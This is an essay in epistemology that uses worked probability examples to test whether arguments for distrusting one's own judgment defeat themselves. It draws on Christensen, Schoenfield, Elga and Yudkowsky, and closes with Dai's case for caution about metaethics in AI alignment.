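Designers who take that advice still have to decide how much weight to give a particular human judgment. The self-defeat reply doesn't help them, because it treats trust as something a person either has or lacks, when people actually trust by degrees. A traveller may be 95% sure of the timetable on the station wall and 60% sure of a stranger's directions. If someone's trust in her own judgment also comes in degrees, it can go down a little and stay there. Two small calculations show how this affects the charge of self-defeat. Their numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of anyone's actual reliability.

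### A judge who doubts her own verdicts

Suppose a judge has to rule on abstract, unfamiliar questions, such as whether a company may delete a simulation that might contain sentient creatures. She thinks there is a 0.2 probability that she is unreliable on them. She gets half of them wrong if she is unreliable and one in ten wrong if she is reliable. She then reads an argument that she is unreliable, and she finds it convincing.

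The argument is abstract and unfamiliar too, so the critic's scope premise holds in full in this example. Even so, the judge's finding it convincing is some evidence that its conclusion is true. If she is unreliable, the conclusion is true, and she had a one in two chance of judging the argument correctly. If she is reliable, she has made a mistake that she had only a one in ten chance of making.

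- Unreliable and convinced: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1
- Reliable and convinced: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- Probability that she is unreliable, now that she finds the argument convincing: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.08) ≈ 0.56

So the argument counts, even though she judged it herself. She has no reason to discount the result further for her own possible unreliability, because the calculation already allows for it. She therefore avoids Plantinga's loop, in which each doubt cancels the one before. If she had found the argument unconvincing, the probability would have fallen to about 0.12.

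The critic would be right about a much worse judge. Suppose an unreliable judge gets nine questions in ten wrong. She would then accept a correct argument for her unreliability one time in ten, as often as a reliable judge would accept it by mistake. Finding the argument convincing would therefore be no evidence either way. In this model, an argument for distrust loses all its force only if its conclusion is that the judge is wrong nearly all the time, which Dai doesn't claim.

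Now suppose that a skilled manipulator wrote the argument and can get it accepted half the time, whether or not the reader is reliable. The two products become 0.1 and 0.4, so the judge's doubt stays at 0.2. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield derives the general rule that a reading from an instrument no better than chance should leave a person's confidence unchanged. If the judge learns about the manipulator only after the argument has convinced her, her doubt should fall from 0.56 to 0.2, its level before she read the argument, rather than to zero, as the restoration premise would suggest.

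Often she won't know whether an argument is honest or manipulative. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she should expect a reliable judge to accept it three times in ten, and her probability that she is unreliable is about 0.29.

What she should do also depends on the stakes. Suppose a wrong ruling does 10 units of harm and can't be reversed, while waiting for good advice does 2 units of harm and leads to the right ruling. The expected harm from ruling now is 10 units times the chance that she is wrong.

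| What the judge has found | Probability that she is unreliable | Expected loss if she rules now | Better to wait (cost 2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest argument convinces her | 0.56 | 3.2 | Yes |
| A manipulator's argument convinces her | 0.20 | 1.8 | No |
| An argument convinces her, with even odds that it is honest | 0.29 | 2.2 | Yes, narrowly |
| An honest argument fails to convince her | 0.12 | 1.5 | No |

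She should wait whenever the probability is above 0.25, so she can have good reason to wait while still thinking she is probably reliable. If the loss from a wrong ruling were 12 instead of 10, she should wait even at 0.2, without having read any argument. When the stakes are high enough, the dispute over self-defeat does not affect what she should do.

The weak point of the calculation is the source of its numbers. Some could come from experiments like those on the order in which people see moral puzzles. But how bad it would be to wrongly delete the creatures is a value judgment, and Dai suspects that people's values are unreliable in such cases. A judge whose concern for simulated creatures had been worn away might enter 1 for that harm where she should enter 10, and the calculation would then favor deleting them.

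### When the rule about disagreement is in dispute

The second calculation concerns a view about disagreement that has also been accused of defeating itself. The epistemologist David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. It seems that both should become much less sure of their answers. According to the *equal weight view*, each should give her friend's opinion as much weight as her own unless, as Machuca puts it, she has a reason independent of the disagreement to prefer one of them. So the friend who got $43 can't argue that the other must have made a mistake because the right answer is $43.

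Equally competent philosophers reject this view, so by its own standard its advocates should doubt it. Suppose that an advocate's own reasons would make her 0.9 confident in the view, and that an equally competent opponent is 0.1 confident in it. If the view holds, she should move to the midpoint, 0.5. If it doesn't, she may stay at 0.9. Since she isn't sure which, she can weight each answer by how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. With c as her confidence in the view:

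c = 0.5c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9 − 0.4c

The solution is 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. At that level, the formula returns the confidence she already has, so she has no reason to change it. She can also approach this value without solving the equation. If she starts at 0.9 and keeps applying the formula, her confidence goes to 0.54, then 0.68, 0.63 and 0.65, and each swing is 40% as large as the one before. Someone who followed the view completely whenever she thought it more likely than not would jump between 0.9 and 0.5 forever, because she would be treating belief as all or nothing.

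A reader of Dai can reason in the same way. Suppose his reasons alone would make her 0.9 confident that people judge badly on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose also that if they do, she should be only 0.5 confident in an argument as unfamiliar as his. She also settles at about 0.64, well above the 0.25 at which the judge had reason to wait.

In discussing skepticism toward philosophy, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne similarly suggests that a method may call for some doubt about itself, but not enough to make us give it up. Shih-Hao Liu, in *Meta-Philosophical Skepticism, Self-Defeat and Pragmatic Justification* (2025), objects that this weakens the skeptic's case, because other philosophical beliefs might then survive the doubt too. That is a problem for a skeptic who wants people to suspend judgment about all of philosophy, but Dai only wants people to be more careful.

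### Whether a rule may exempt itself

Adam Elga, a philosopher who had defended the equal weight view, answered the charge of self-defeat by arguing that the view must make an exception for itself. He compared it to a magazine that reviews both consumer goods and other consumer magazines. If its editors recommend one toaster and also recommend following a rival magazine that favours a different toaster, nobody can take all of their advice. To be consistent, they have to rank their own magazine first. Elga thinks any fundamental rule for forming beliefs must make the same exception for itself, so the exception isn't special pleading.

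Liu replies that there are other ways to be consistent, such as dropping the rule. This seems right, so Elga has shown only that a person who keeps the rule must exempt it. This doesn't give anyone a reason to keep the rule. In any case, Dai can't use the exemption, because it applies to fundamental rules, and his claim that people judge badly outside a small region is about how minds work. A person can be unsure about that without being inconsistent.

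Elga seems to be right that something has to be exempt from doubt. In the calculation above, the advocate doubts the equal weight view but not the rule of weighting each answer by its probability. An opponent could reject that rule, and she would then need another rule to decide how far to listen to him. Still, the rule she exempts is much less controversial than the equal weight view.

Christensen replies to the charge of self-defeat that a rule may be correct even if, in some circumstances, people shouldn't believe it. His example is a modest principle that hardly anybody would deny. If you have thought casually about something for ten minutes, and then learn that many smarter, better-informed people have thought hard about it and all reached the opposite conclusion, you aren't justified in sticking to yours. But if you had accepted this principle after ten casual minutes of thought, and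 then learned that all the experts rejected it, you would no longer be justified in believing it. That possibility doesn't make the principle false. This suggests that critics can't refute the corruptibility argument just by showing that it can undermine itself, though it doesn't show that anybody is justified in believing the argument now.

John Pittard gives a different answer, which Liu also describes. Suppose an advocate of the equal weight view meets an opponent who thinks people should stick to their own opinions. If she lowers her confidence in her view, she defers to him about what to believe but still handles the disagreement her way. If she keeps her confidence, she holds on to her belief but handles the disagreement his way. Both responses are partial concessions, so she can be loyal to her view without abandoning it. Liu objects that if both are equally loyal, she has no reason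 to choose the one that keeps her view intact. With the calculation, she doesn't have to choose, because she can lower her confidence part of the way.

### The pilot's arithmetic

Christensen thinks that evidence about one's own reasoning can force a person to fall short of some ideal whatever she does. DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, illustrates this with a pilot named Andy. She has flown 5,000 of the 16,000 miles to Hawaii, and her tank, which holds enough fuel for 20,000 miles, is three-quarters full. She correctly works out that she has enough fuel, since she can fly 15,000 miles and has 11,000 to go. Then air traffic control warns her that a drop in her oxygen supply has probably distorted her reasoning without her noticing.

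If Andy remains certain, she ignores a credible warning that she may have made a mistake, but if she becomes unsure, she doubts something that her evidence guarantees. Christensen holds that respecting one's evidence and respecting one's fallibility are both ideals, and that Andy can't satisfy both.

This is a problem for Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of degrees of confidence. On this theory, someone who learns a fact should adopt the confidence in a claim that she previously assigned on the supposition that the fact was true. Before take-off, Andy would have said that if the gauges gave these readings, she would have enough fuel, and that a shortage of oxygen in her brain makes no difference to how far a plane can fly. So the theory seems to imply that she should disregard the warning, which most people think would be reckless.

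Schoenfield considers an obvious remedy, which is to treat one's own reasoning as an instrument. This works well for the senses. Someone who sees a wall that looks red becomes confident that it is red, and if she learns that her colour vision is no better than chance, she returns to the confidence she had before she looked. But she finds that the remedy breaks down when the instrument is supposed to detect what the evidence makes it rational to believe:

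1. Suppose that Andy doesn't know whether the gauge readings support "enough fuel" or "not enough", and that she uses her reasoning to find out.
2. After the warning, her confidence that they support "enough fuel" should return to its starting point, and that has to be 0.5 if the warning is to leave her undecided about the fuel.
3. But if she started at 0.5, the readings by themselves should have left her undecided about the fuel.
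4. So, as she can work out, the readings support neither answer by themselves. Her reasoning had nothing to detect.

Schoenfield sketches a remedy in which Andy has two kinds of confidence, the quick opinion she would give at once if asked and the considered opinion she is disposed to reach after careful thought. In her quick opinion, she defers to her considered opinion as she would to an expert's, until she hears about the oxygen. She is then unsure about her own mind and its accuracy, rather than about what rationality requires. The judge in the first calculation escapes the difficulty in a similar way. She is asking how often she gets things wrong, which is a plain fact about her, and her finding an argument convincing is evidence about it.

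A person who distrusts her own judgment should sometimes become more confident. In another of DiPaolo's examples, a Republican named Ron and a Democrat named Don each expect their own party to win an election, and each learns that he tends to underrate the chances of political outcomes he wants. Both should become more confident. If a person knows which way her judgment leans, she can correct it. A persuader's aim is often known, so someone who has just listened to one can move back a little toward her earlier opinion, but a corruption that nobody designed is harder to correct for.

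### Whether to defer to doubt

In *Deferring to Doubt*, Schoenfield asks when people should give up beliefs they can't defend without relying on something they have come to doubt. One example is a detective who studies the evidence late at night and concludes that Lucy, one of two suspects, stole some jewels. Her partner points out that her late-night reasoning has been no better than chance. Most people think she should go back to even odds between the suspects. But hardly anyone gives up the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, though nobody can defend it without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

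Christensen and Vavova have suggested that these cases differ because the detective has an independent reason to think she is *mistaken*, while people who set aside their trust in past experience merely lack an independent reason to think they are *right*. Schoenfield doesn't deny that this distinction could be a truth about rationality, but she argues that it can't guide someone who is trying to reach the truth.

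If the detective still relies on her late-night reasoning when she asks whether to give up her belief, she can say that her reasoning points to Lucy, so she must have been lucky this time. Giving up the belief would then look like throwing away information. If she has already set the reasoning aside, nothing supports the belief, and she should give it up. She either relies on the reasoning or she doesn't, so she has no neutral standpoint. Having an independent reason to think she is mistaken makes no difference to her deliberation from either standpoint.

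Schoenfield takes this to support the very permissive conclusion that people may either keep or give up their beliefs when they get evidence that they have reasoned badly. Even skepticism is permitted but not required. She thinks that deferring to doubt is something that happens to us. If she is right, neither Dai, who distrusts his values, nor a critic who goes on trusting hers can show that the other is failing as a truth-seeker.

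Her argument concerns someone who is already thinking a question through, but people can also plan ahead how they will reason. Schoenfield imagines an engineer who programs a robot to explore Mars. How much the engineer programs the robot to doubt itself depends on how reliable she thinks it will be. If she is certain that it will reason correctly, she will program it to ignore Martians who claim that robots like it malfunction there. If she thinks its calculations are no better than chance when its battery is low, she will program it to discard any calculation it made on a low battery.

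We can't judge ourselves entirely from outside, as the engineer can judge the robot. But a pilot can decide on the ground to obey oxygen warnings, before she has made any calculation she might feel sure of. Alignment researchers also choose procedures in advance, so they can ask which procedure is likely to work for people who sometimes reason badly, without settling what each person could justify to herself at the time.

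### Acting on a distrust one can't fully justify

Yudkowsky, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), argues that humans evolved to seize power while sincerely believing that they were doing it for the good of the tribe. Someone who concludes that she should cheat her way into power for everyone's benefit should therefore remember that her "corrupted hardware" would have produced that conclusion whether or not it was true. He recommends a flat rule against cheating to seize power, even when it would be for the good of the tribe. A person can follow this rule without finding the flaw in her argument for breaking it.

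He treats the trolley problem similarly. He accepts that a differently built mind might be right to kill one person to save five, but says that a human can't know, as the problem requires, that there is no other way.

Yudkowsky worked out the rule with the same fallible brain he distrusts, so a critic could say his argument defeats itself. But he suspects a particular bias, in favour of the thinker's own power, and the rule restrains the thinker, so that bias is unlikely to have produced it, at least when people adopt the rule for themselves. If a ruler teaches it to his subjects, they have more reason to be suspicious.

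Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes a broader policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he read eccentric theories of ancient history, he found each one convincing, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that on subjects where false arguments persuade him as readily as true ones, being persuaded is no evidence, and he should keep the opinion he started with. The judge responds to the manipulator in the same way. In ancient history, Alexander can fall back on the consensus of scholars. Scholars have no such consensus on the moral status of simulated creatures, so someone who refuses to be moved by argument keeps whatever opinion she happened to have. Alexander also saw a drawback to his policy, and was glad that some people still take strange arguments seriously, because they are the ones who find out when something everybody believes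 is wrong.

A person can also look for better evidence. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses what he calls gray cases, in which learning where a belief came from gives someone reason to worry but not enough reason to give the belief up. In one example, Silvia, a historian of medicine who grew up in a communist household, concludes from confidential documents that the Soviets once contained an outbreak of plague. A friend suggests that her upbringing has biased her. Yarandi thinks Silvia may keep her belief but has a reason to check it. She could try to find out how strongly her upbringing affects her judgment, look for more documents, or see whether people without her background draw the same conclusion from the documents she has.

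Yarandi thinks this kind of reason makes checking praiseworthy but never obligatory, as far as the pursuit of truth goes. He allows that a job may create an obligation to check, and an engineer whose system will affect millions of people presumably has one. The third kind of check is the hardest to apply to values. If Dai is right about human minds in general, nobody is free of the influence in question, though some people will have been less exposed to a particular persuader.

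Liu argues that people may even *believe* premises that they can't defend against the charge of self-defeat. In his example, Sam says the library opens at eight and Emma says nine, and they seem equally reliable. If nothing depends on the answer yet, it is sensible to suspend judgment. The principle of suspending judgment when equally reliable people disagree undermines itself if such people disagree about the principle, but following it still saves us from hasty decisions. Liu thinks a belief can be justified because holding it contributes to a flourishing life, even when the evidence for it falls short.

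This would let Dai keep his premises, but his critic could answer that trusting human judgment also contributes to a flourishing life. And someone with corrupted values may be wrong about what flourishing is. Dai's advice doesn't need this kind of justification, because the judge had a reason to wait once she saw a modest chance that she was unreliable, and she could see that without believing anything beyond her evidence.

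### Dai's advice against rolling your own metaethics

In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai proposed that people be as wary in metaethics, the study of what values are, and in other areas of philosophy that matter for AI as cryptographers are in their own field. Cryptographers warn everyone not to "roll your own crypto" because they so often see homemade systems broken. Dai saw this as an intern in the cryptography department of a software company, where he had to test a random number generator that a colleague had invented instead of using an established one. He had no experience of this kind of code-breaking, but he soon found a way to predict the generator's output.

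Dai explains how a mistake could be disastrous. If there are moral truths independent of human attitudes, an AI should be able to discover them, and aligning it with human values would be the wrong goal. If there are none, building an AI to look for them could end very badly. And if its designers assumed that people can't be mistaken about their values, the AI would do nothing to help people find such mistakes. Philosophers rarely have decisive tests like the one the random number generator failed, since anyone willing to accept strange consequences can keep almost any theory. So Dai asks his readers to consider how many people confidently hold incompatible positions, and how likely it is that their own position is the right one.

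That question resembles the equal weight view, and it also applies to Dai's own advice. He admits that he has almost always failed to persuade people to be less confident, so by his own test he should be less confident too. But he could become much less confident and still have reason to follow the advice, if a mistaken theory of value could do far more damage than a delay.

One of Dai's readers objected that the warning suits software engineers but not cryptographers, who would never invent new algorithms if they followed it. The reader thought alignment researchers are more like cryptographers. Dai pointed to a footnote saying that people should keep thinking up new ideas, but shouldn't use them in highly consequential ways until others have reviewed them extensively and broadly agreed that they are safe. This answers the objection for research. Another reader predicted that in practice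 people would go along with those around them, which is harder to rule out.

When someone asked what to do instead, Dai suggested designing AI systems whose safety doesn't depend on controversial philosophy, and explaining why the result would be acceptable on each plausible view. He also suggested working on how philosophical reasoning itself should proceed, though he thought a breakthrough that everyone could accept was unlikely. If both prove too hard, he said, researchers should tell company leaders, governments and the public so plainly, and support a pause in AI development.

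A programmer who follows the cryptographers' advice loses very little, because she can use an established algorithm straight away. Dai acknowledges that philosophy has no established theory of value for designers to use in the meantime. The loss from waiting could therefore be much larger than the 2 in the judge's calculation, for example if sick people die for lack of treatments that AI would have helped to find. How to weigh those deaths against the risk of building the wrong values into a powerful system is an unfamiliar moral question.
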